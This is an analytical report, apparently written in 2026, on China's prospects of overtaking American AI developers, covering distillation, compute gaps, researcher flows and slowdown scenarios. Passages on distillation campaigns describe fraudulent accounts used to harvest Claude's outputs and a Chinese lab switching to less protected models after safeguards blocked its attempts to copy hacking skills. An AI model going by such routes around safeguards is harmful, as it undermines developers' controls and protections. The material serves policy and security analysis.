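The developer sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and collects its answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict those answers one token at a time, much as in pretraining. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) credits Geoffrey Hinton and others with introducing the method in 2015.

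If a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, reinforcement learning has to generate about that many to find one success, and the score doesn't show which of the thousands of words in the successful attempt mattered. If a teacher model can already solve the problem, its developer has already spent the compute on failed attempts. The teacher can supply a worked solution straight away, and the student model can learn from every token of it.

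DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME, a mathematics contest; MATH, a set of easier contest problems; and GPQA, a set of science questions.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
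| Qwen student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives a total of about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 could do that in about three weeks, while pretraining DeepSeek's V3 took more than 4,000 times as much compute. But distillation did not replace the pretraining that Alibaba had already done on the Qwen models.

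The smallest student kept most of R1's skill on MATH but scored 51 percentage points lower than R1 on AIME. Its GPQA score was not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Small students can store less of the teacher's knowledge, but this matters little for a model as large as Kimi K3.

### What the American companies and government allege

In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of harvesting their models' outputs, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told the House of Representatives that DeepSeek had repeatedly tried to distil its models.

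Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail, describing more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. To identify the companies, Anthropic matched request metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

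In a White House memorandum of 23 April known as NSTM-4, science adviser Michael Kratsios also accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He said this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names seven Chinese companies and counts exchanges for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

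| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of these exchanges had uses other than producing answers for a student model to imitate. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software, and Zhipu used it to grade answers and clean up training data. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Using Claude partly as a research assistant could help the Chinese companies even if they never trained on its answers.

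On 8 September, three American security agencies went further and accused six Chinese companies of making distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The published exchange counts can't support that claim, because they don't show how much the models improved. Chan had told Congress in April that distillation could improve models only "to a limited extent" and did not fully explain Chinese progress.

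Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions, and the company supports export controls and competes with the firms it accuses. The best independent evidence comes from Chinese documents. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs. The review makes it hard to argue that Americans made up the practice, but it doesn't measure how much any leading model gained from it.

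### The charge against Kimi K3

In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. Researchers quickly objected that there was no public evidence of this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had also used OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI did accuse Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

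In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, McGuire pointed out that K3 often calls itself Claude and writes in a similar style to Fable. This is weak evidence of copying, because text written by Claude is common on the web and could have entered K3's training data from there. Some of the answers may also have come from Claude itself, if Moonshot was passing requests to it. Testing the downloadable version of K3 would rule this out.

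The September advisory alleged that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" for K3, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). But Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign, published the same month, describes requests that went mostly to its Opus models and does not mention Fable. Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers, though the claim about Fable has less support.

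### The Chinese replies

China's embassy called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. After the charge against K3, the Ministry of Commerce said the United States had no evidence or legal basis and was applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. CSET's translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, notes that the ministry both denied the distillation and defended it as common practice.

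The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones to be copies. K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5, which is too short a time for Moonshot to have built the whole model from Fable's answers, but long enough to have added some of them late in training. A developer can also quickly change which model it copies, as MiniMax reportedly did within a day.

Distillation is standard practice, and Anthropic itself calls the method legitimate. American developers distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained the early open models Alpaca and Vicuna on outputs from OpenAI's models. Fudan University also points to Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. That comparison is weaker, because Moonshot had published K2.5 for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell access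 to Claude in China.

Tian Feng, a former research head at SenseTime, accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). SenseTime is one of the seven companies Anthropic named. A Chinese specialist told Caixin that neither Chinese nor American law clearly defines distillation, which may be why American companies have lobbied governments instead of suing.

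### How much compute does distillation save?

Epoch AI's best guess, based on thin evidence, is that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. On GPQA, the distilled Qwen models matched models that had used several times as much pretraining compute. On MATH, the saving was a factor of a hundred or more. The gap suggests that distillation can transfer a narrow skill using very little compute, but that it improves general ability much less.

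Broader comparisons show smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, and voters comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge.

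By the formula for the lag in the previous section, a fourfold saving in compute equals about six months of progress if effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would then trail by about four months instead of almost eleven. This estimate overstates the benefit of distillation, because it assumes the saving applies to everything the developer does, including pretraining.

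The amount of data does not seriously limit copying. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what it takes to distil R1. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls the benefits "very jagged". They are largest where a developer has no system of its own for training a particular skill, and much of the rest is routine work such as cleaning data.

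ByteDance reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Yet in March 2026 it had the top Chinese model on Arena. If this account is right, a Chinese company can get close to the frontier without copying American models, at least if it is as rich as ByteDance.

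### What distillation can't supply

A student model that only imitates its teacher is trained on the situations the teacher got into, which include few of the mistakes the student will make. This matters most in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.5 per cent of the time completes a 50-step task without an error 78 per cent of the time, but at 98 per cent per step it succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. To become reliable, the student needs to train on its own attempts, including failed ones, and learn to recover from its mistakes.

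That practice is reinforcement learning. A teacher can help by grading attempts, as DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do, but the student's developer still needs realistic tasks and has to generate the attempts on its own chips. Guyot (2026) similarly concludes in *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* that distillation lowers some costs without removing the shortage of computing power. Anthropic uses this point to argue for chip controls, and McGuire agrees that restricting compute is the best way to limit what China gains from copying.

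Chinese developers that distil American models also depend on the models' owners, who can restrict access. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its restricted Mythos models, which leaves Chinese companies learning from weaker ones.

### Do K3's weak hacking results point to distillation?

K3 did much worse at hacking than expected from its general scores. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's safeguards could explain the gap. They block advanced requests for help with hacking, and such answers would therefore be rare in any data that Moonshot collected from Claude, so K3 could have learned Claude's coding skills without learning to attack systems.

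Three facts make this plausible explanation hard to rely on. Chinese models were already weak at hacking in 2025. K3 also did poorly on very hard mathematics, which no safeguard blocks. Anthropic reports that distilled reasoning can improve hacking ability even when the training data contain little about hacking, so missing answers should not have held K3 back so much. Limited practice on long, difficult tasks would be a simpler explanation for K3's weakness in both hacking and mathematics.

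Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is a better test of whether access to a teacher's hacking answers matters. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Zhipu tried to copy hacking skills from Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to less protected American models. Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. This fits the idea that copying a less protected teacher made GLM-5.3 better at hacking. But Zhipu had also built its own hacking challenges, and nobody outside the company knows how much of the improvement came from training on them.

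### Has the American response slowed Chinese developers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by early April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. NSTM-4 called for more sharing between companies and the government, and a presidential memorandum in June told agencies to form partnerships with developers for this purpose.

Congress is considering the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require the government to assess copying campaigns, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others replied in July with a letter urging lawmakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. Beijing has threatened "countermeasures"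 if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

Developers have also made their models harder to copy. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which gives a student model less to learn from. It also asks some suspicious customers to verify their identity. Early results in October suggested that such measures cut distillers' data by 90 to 99 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

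Even a 99 per cent cut in the tokens Chinese developers collect might leave them enough to distil a model. MiniMax's estimated 100 billion tokens came from about 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.2 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 12 billion, three times what it takes to distil R1, although summaries of a model's reasoning are less useful than the full reasoning. Martindale adds that companies can buy conversations recorded by third parties, which American developers find harder to prevent.

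The capability gap widened in the autumn, as expected if the defences were working, but new tests and a rapid American advance explain much of that. Chinese developers could also keep using data they had collected earlier. Models trained mostly after September will provide better evidence. If those models improve much more slowly at reasoning and coding while Chinese computing power keeps growing, the defences will be a likely cause.

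### Stealing the weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the model itself rather than a sample of its answers. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A Chinese developer that stole the best American model would match its capabilities as soon as it could run the model. The developer could also remove the safeguards, train the model further and use it for research, and no American company could cut off access.

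The accusations described above concern the use of models' outputs, not the theft of their weights. Stealing a model's weights would also let a Chinese developer match only that model. The original developer would still have more chips, its training methods and probably a successor under way. A stolen model would threaten the American lead most if AI research came to depend heavily on the best available model, but the thief would still need enough computing power to run many copies and improve on them.

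### Can a copier pass the company it copies?

A student model can outperform its teacher on some tasks. If a teacher solves a problem three times in ten, eight independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 94 per cent of the time. A developer that can check the solutions can keep only the correct ones, and a student trained on them may succeed more often than the teacher. Combining the strengths of several teachers can also help, and the American agencies accuse Moonshot of using 18 American models.

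But the company that owns the teacher model can do all of this too, with more chips and unrestricted access to the model. Copying would also help a Chinese developer less as it approached its American rivals. Once it was ahead, it would have no stronger model to learn from, while American companies could learn from its model's answers, or from the weights if it published them.

Distillation can still make overtaking more likely by narrowing the gap. A company that catches up several months sooner can spend more of its limited compute on new ideas. A discovery worth six months of progress could put it ahead if it trails by four months, but not if it trails by eleven. The company's own researchers would have to make that discovery.

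## Does China have the researchers to lead?

China trains more of the world's leading AI researchers than any other country, and by 2025 it also employed more of them than the United States. A shortage of talent is therefore unlikely to be what keeps Chinese developers behind. But most counts cover people who publish papers, and the American companies with the best models publish little.

### Where leading researchers study and work

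The main talent trackers count people with papers at NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, which accepts about a quarter of submissions. The latest is Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published in September 2026. As Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, the 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced just over 10,000 of them from first degree to current employer. The 2019 figures below come from an earlier tracker with a sample of 675, which Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) describe in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

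| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |

Ma and Yang relied on self-reported career histories, which were complete for only 40 per cent of authors. If Chinese researchers fill in their histories more fully than others do, the tracker overstates China's lead. The Economist avoided this problem by randomly sampling 600 papers from the same conference. It found a slightly smaller lead, with 37 per cent of authors working in China and 32 per cent in the United States.

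Both counts probably overstate China's strength for another reason. The Economist notes that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive companies. In 2022 Google employed more of these authors than any other institution. Peking University and Tsinghua University now rank first and second, but that may only mean that Google is publishing less.

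American developers also depend heavily on people from China. About 35 per cent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions earned their first degree in China, and as many earned theirs in the United States. Of 483 people who contributed to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, 15 per cent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution.

### Papers and graduates

China leads the world in AI publications and citations, according to Stanford HAI. It produces 23.2 per cent of all AI papers, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). It produced 33 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024. At ICLR, a leading conference, American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one in 2021 but only narrowly in 2025, according to The Stanford Review, a student publication.

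When a country publishes the best papers, other countries benefit too. The most-cited paper of this century, on a network design called ResNet, came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, and nearly every generative AI model now uses its ideas. The paper's lead author, He Kaiming, has since moved to MIT and Google DeepMind, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article by Ma.

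Sources differ on whether China or the United States has more AI researchers. Stanford HAI says the United States has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. The data company Digital Science, cited by 凤凰网, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI includes developers, which may explain much of the difference. Students make up 47 per cent of China's total, compared with about 30 per cent in the West. At those rates, excluding students would leave about 27,000 researchers in China and about 10,000 in the United States.

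China's universities will keep adding to its pool of researchers. In 2020 they awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering, compared with 500,000 in the United States. With about four times the population, China produces slightly fewer of these graduates per head, but the absolute number matters more for staffing AI companies. China also added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes after 2018, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. The first graduates of these four-year courses are only a few years into their careers.

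### What DeepSeek's author lists show

DeepSeek shows how far a Chinese company can get with mostly home-trained staff. Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025) uses OpenAlex, a public database of research, to look up the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. Of the 201 with known affiliations, 111 (55 per cent) had studied and worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for one year.

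A June 2026 update of the study for the Hoover Institution added the papers on V3.2 and V4. The share with purely Chinese careers barely changed, at 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5 per cent. Another 85 of the papers' 356 authors had no known affiliation, so the true share could be anywhere from 41 per cent, if all 85 had been abroad, to 65 per cent, if none had.

OpenAlex may also have confused people who share a name. The American institutions in the 2025 study include a children's hospital, a cancer centre and several drug companies. The study also shows Liang Wenfeng moving repeatedly between China and the United States, which is unlikely because he ran a Chinese hedge fund before founding DeepSeek. Such errors would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The Economist found that none of R1's core contributors had a foreign degree.

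However, about a quarter of the people listed on the V3 paper worked in data annotation, business or compliance. If they were less likely than the researchers to have studied abroad, the study overstates how many of DeepSeek's researchers trained only in China.

The study shows that Chinese universities can supply most of the people needed to build a near-frontier model. It doesn't show that China could do without foreign training, because the 80 authors with American experience are the most cited in the group. It also covers only one company. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in claiming that China's frontier AI "is being built by talent that never left the country", because Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

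### Who leaves and who returns

Most Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. Ten had moved to China, including Yang, who founded the company that built Kimi K3. The retention rate can therefore understate the effect of the few who return.

The larger change is that fewer researchers leave China. Among NeurIPS authors with a Chinese first degree, the share working in China rose from about a third in 2019 to between 68 and 69 per cent in 2025. Stanford HAI found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. These figures imply that arrivals were still at about 55 per cent of their 2017 level a year earlier, so much of the fall was recent. More researchers were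 still entering the United States than leaving it, according to Fortune (2026).

Chinese researchers who trained abroad are also becoming more likely to return. Of the Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, 28 per cent had returned to China by 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2019. Some returnees joined leading developers. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes the computer vision researcher Ling Haibin, though not everyone on the list works on AI.

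China has had much less success recruiting foreigners, despite a new visa for scientists and generous grants. For every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had moved the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). American companies can recruit from the whole world, while Chinese ones mostly recruit from China and its diaspora.

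American companies still pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. Its figures for DeepSeek, 50,000 to 100,000 yuan a month paid 14 times a year, come to $100,000 to $200,000 at the ordinary exchange rate. Epoch says the American salaries are around twice as high even after adjusting for purchasing power, but the gap seems to be about twofold before that adjustment, and lower Chinese prices would make it smaller. Chinese AI and chip companies also give engineers shares to keep them, and a state recruitment scheme, the Qiming Plan, offers returnees more than 700,000 yuan a year and help with housing.

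American policy has made it harder for Chinese researchers to move to the United States. Since 2018, Chinese students have faced visa restrictions, long delays and suspicion of espionage. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. The Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers. The fee is about 30 per cent of a junior researcher's yearly pay at OpenAI, which could afford it more easily than a university or a small start-up could. Ma recommends lifting the limits on Chinese graduate students, because American progress depends heavily on them.

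Beijing also restricts AI researchers' travel, though there is little public evidence of how widely. In early 2025, news outlets reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. Such limits may help keep staff and secrets in China, but they could also deter researchers thinking of returning.

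Restrictions on both sides slow the spread of practical knowledge that researchers pass on in person and rarely write down. A specialist quoted in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) expects elite researchers to keep moving while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. China probably has more to lose from this, because American companies publish less about their methods than Chinese ones do.

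### Many laboratories, few chips

The top Chinese developer changes often. No single ranking covers the whole period, so the table combines several.

| Date | Model | Developer | Where it led Chinese or open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | ECI |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba | ECI |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | CAISI's tests |
| March 2026 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | ByteDance | Arena |
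| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | Artificial Analysis index |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Artificial Analysis index |
| December 2026 | MiniMax-M4 | MiniMax | Artificial Analysis index |

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) argues that this depth is a strength because the failure of one or two companies would not remove China from the frontier. New competitors also come from unexpected places, such as Meituan, a food-delivery company that trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips.

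Stanford HAI's count of notable models in 2025 suggests that American AI development is only moderately more concentrated than China's. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced 38 of the 50 American models, or 76 per cent. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tsinghua University produced 19 of China's 30, or 63 per cent.

Gul also suggests that Chinese companies could each lead in a different field, as ByteDance may in video. That would not give China a lasting lead in general-purpose models, because such a lead requires one developer to combine many abilities in a single system.

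The objection to having so many developers is that they divide a small supply of chips. If ten companies shared China's estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents equally, each would have 280,000, less than a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Whether this slows research depends on how much the companies duplicate one another's work. If research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies, each of the ten companies would work at 1/√10, or 32 per cent, of the speed of a single company with all the chips. Together they would progress 3.2 times as fast as that company if they never repeated an experiment, but only 32 per cent as fast if they all made the same discoveries.

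Chinese developers reduce duplicated work by publishing their methods, but each still has to train and serve its own models. Dividing the chips among them lets them explore many ideas but makes it harder to build one model that beats OpenAI's. A merger or a state decision could concentrate the chips, at the risk of backing the wrong company.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A simple formula gives a sense of scale. Suppose that researchers and compute matter equally, so that

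research speed ∝ √(number of researchers × compute).

A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would then need ten times as many equally good researchers to keep up. The table shows Chinese research speed as a percentage of American speed, using the formula with the two estimates of China's advantage in researcher numbers and the two estimates of the compute gap between leading companies.

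| China's advantage in researchers | Tenfold compute gap | 3.5-fold compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as many (NeurIPS authors) | 35% | 59% |
| 3.6 times as many (Digital Science) | 60% | 102% |

China catches up with the United States only in the most favourable case. That case is unrealistic because it assumes that national headcounts carry over to individual companies, when many of China's researchers are students or work at universities with few chips. Epoch AI says the companies with the most compute probably also have the best researchers, since they can pay the most. These companies have produced most of the major advances in language models.

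The formula could still understate the effect of exceptional researchers. A researcher with good judgement saves compute by choosing the right experiments, and an important new idea may need only a small test. China's large pool of researchers gives it more chances to find such an idea. This is the most plausible way for talent to put China ahead.

China's advantage in the number of researchers will probably shrink as AI systems do more of the research, because those systems need chips to run.

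## What would have to happen for China to move ahead?

None of the routes described so far would by itself give a Chinese developer a lasting lead. China would probably need several of them at once, or a slowdown in the United States, to move ahead.

### How long does a tenfold gap take to close?

If both countries' computing power grows at a steady rate, then

years to close the gap = ln(gap) ÷ ln(Chinese growth ÷ American growth).

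Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese developers' compute grows fourfold a year and American developers' threefold. A tenfold gap shrinks to 7.5-fold after one year and 5.6-fold after two, and closes after eight. If American growth is instead 1.5-fold a year, the same tenfold gap closes in 2.3 years.

| Chinese growth per year | American growth per year | Years to close a 10-fold gap | Years to close a 5-fold gap |
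|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| 8-fold | 3-fold | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 4-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | Never | Never |

Only the ratio of the two growth rates matters, so halving American growth helps China exactly as much as doubling its own.

Threefold growth in compute is realistic for the American labs. 虎嗅网 cites a December 2026 estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have the equivalent of 1.8 million B300s, or 4.5 million H100s, by the end of the year. That is 2.6 times Epoch AI's end-of-2025 figure for OpenAI and 3.8 times its figure for Anthropic. By the same estimate, each company has five times as much compute as ByteDance's main AI research team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

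Fourfold growth is much less realistic for China as a whole. Epoch expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and other Chinese designers perhaps another 220,000. ChinaTalk estimates that China could already use 2.8 million, so the new chips would raise the total only 1.4-fold, even if Chinese companies kept every chip they rent abroad. At that rate, China would take almost seven years to close a tenfold gap, even if American computing power stopped growing. A single company can grow faster by taking a larger share of China's chips, as DeepSeek plans to do.

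Closing the gap would also only bring China level with the United States. If China's compute then grew fourfold a year and US compute grew threefold, China would have a third more compute a year later. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, that lead is equal to little more than a month of progress.

### Could Chinese chip output reach parity by 2030?

Epoch expects Nvidia to produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress (IFP) that the United States will produce 43 to 111 times as much as Huawei that year, or 6.89 million B300-equivalents against 62,000 to 160,000. Epoch's figure for Huawei is higher, at about 350,000 B300-equivalents. Hudson also expects the performance gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's best chips to grow from five to eight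 times now to perhaps 17 times by 2027.

Parity in AI chip output looks out of reach in 2030, even on favourable assumptions. In Epoch's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. If other Chinese designers kept their present share of national output, the total would be 15 to 22.5 million. Even the top of that range is slightly below the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia alone in 2026, so China would fall short in 2030 even if Nvidia's output did not grow after 2026.

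Later dates depend on EUV lithography, which AI Futures Project expects China to start using for large-scale production between 2037 and 2044. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "very, very close" behind, but Epoch AI replied that major bottlenecks remained and gave no year for parity. Even after China matched yearly chip output, American companies would own more chips from earlier years.

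Buying chips would be quicker. The Institute for Progress estimated that with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, Chinese developers could build training clusters as capable as American clusters of Blackwell chips for about 50 per cent more. Washington would have to license far more chips than it has so far, and Beijing would have to allow them in. The extra cost of matching clusters of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would be higher.

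### What if American growth stalls?

Several events in autumn 2026 made an American slowdown easier to imagine. On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures (Political Wire, 2026, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*). Two days later, The Next Web reported, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*).

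American spending could fall a long way and still exceed China's. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The USCC cites estimates for China in 2025 that range from under $40 billion for its major cloud providers to $98 billion for all AI spending. Bloomberg Intelligence expected the cloud providers' spending to stay flat in 2026. If the American companies halved their budgets, they would still spend three to eight times the Chinese estimates. Local opposition to data centres may also move them elsewhere instead of stopping them.

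A financial slump could hurt Chinese developers too. Zhipu and MiniMax together raised over $1 billion from investors in Hong Kong in January, according to The Decoder. They would find it harder to raise money in a falling market. State support would protect some Chinese companies, but it can't supply memory or lithography machines that don't exist.

The American companies might also slow down on purpose. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Two months later, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that shared safety standards be based on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models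 well enough.

Such limits might slow American companies less than they appear to. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the wait to find better training methods. They could move quickly once the limit was lifted.

China could move ahead if a complete halt stopped American developers but did not bind Chinese ones. A Chinese developer eight months behind could reach the frozen American level in about eight months if it kept up its recent pace, since the methods and models it had been copying would still exist. After that, it would have nobody to follow and would probably slow down, but any progress would put it ahead. To stay ahead for a year after the halt ended, it would need a large lead by then, because the American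 companies would still have several times as much compute.

### A Chinese discovery at the right moment

A new method can raise a model's capability by more than the present gap between US and Chinese models. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. If those scores are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Epoch scored o3 at 146.8, the 22-point difference equals more than a year of recent frontier progress and exceeds the early 2026 gap of about eight points.

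OpenAI gained those 22 points in stages, though. DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, before o3 came out. A Chinese company that made a similar discovery would probably also reveal it through early products before it got the full benefit.

The company would need enough chips to use what it found. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only a "critical mass" of chips large enough to match leading training runs, not parity. This is a good reason not to treat a tenfold gap as decisive. But CSIS adds that on current trends, training one frontier model will take millions of chips by 2030, so the critical mass keeps rising.

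Timing matters because gains from more compute and better methods multiply. If a Chinese company with a fifth of its rival's compute found a method that made its compute three times as effective, today it would still have only 60 per cent of its rival's effective compute. If its compute had first grown fourfold in a year when the rival's grew 1.5-fold, the gap would have shrunk to about 1.9-fold, and the same discovery would put it 1.6-fold ahead. This is a more plausible way to overtake than a single tenfold discovery, but it still requires an American slowdown, fast Chinese growth and a discovery that stays secret.

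### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these possibilities become less likely if AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, because American companies have better models and more chips to run them on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when the company's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March.

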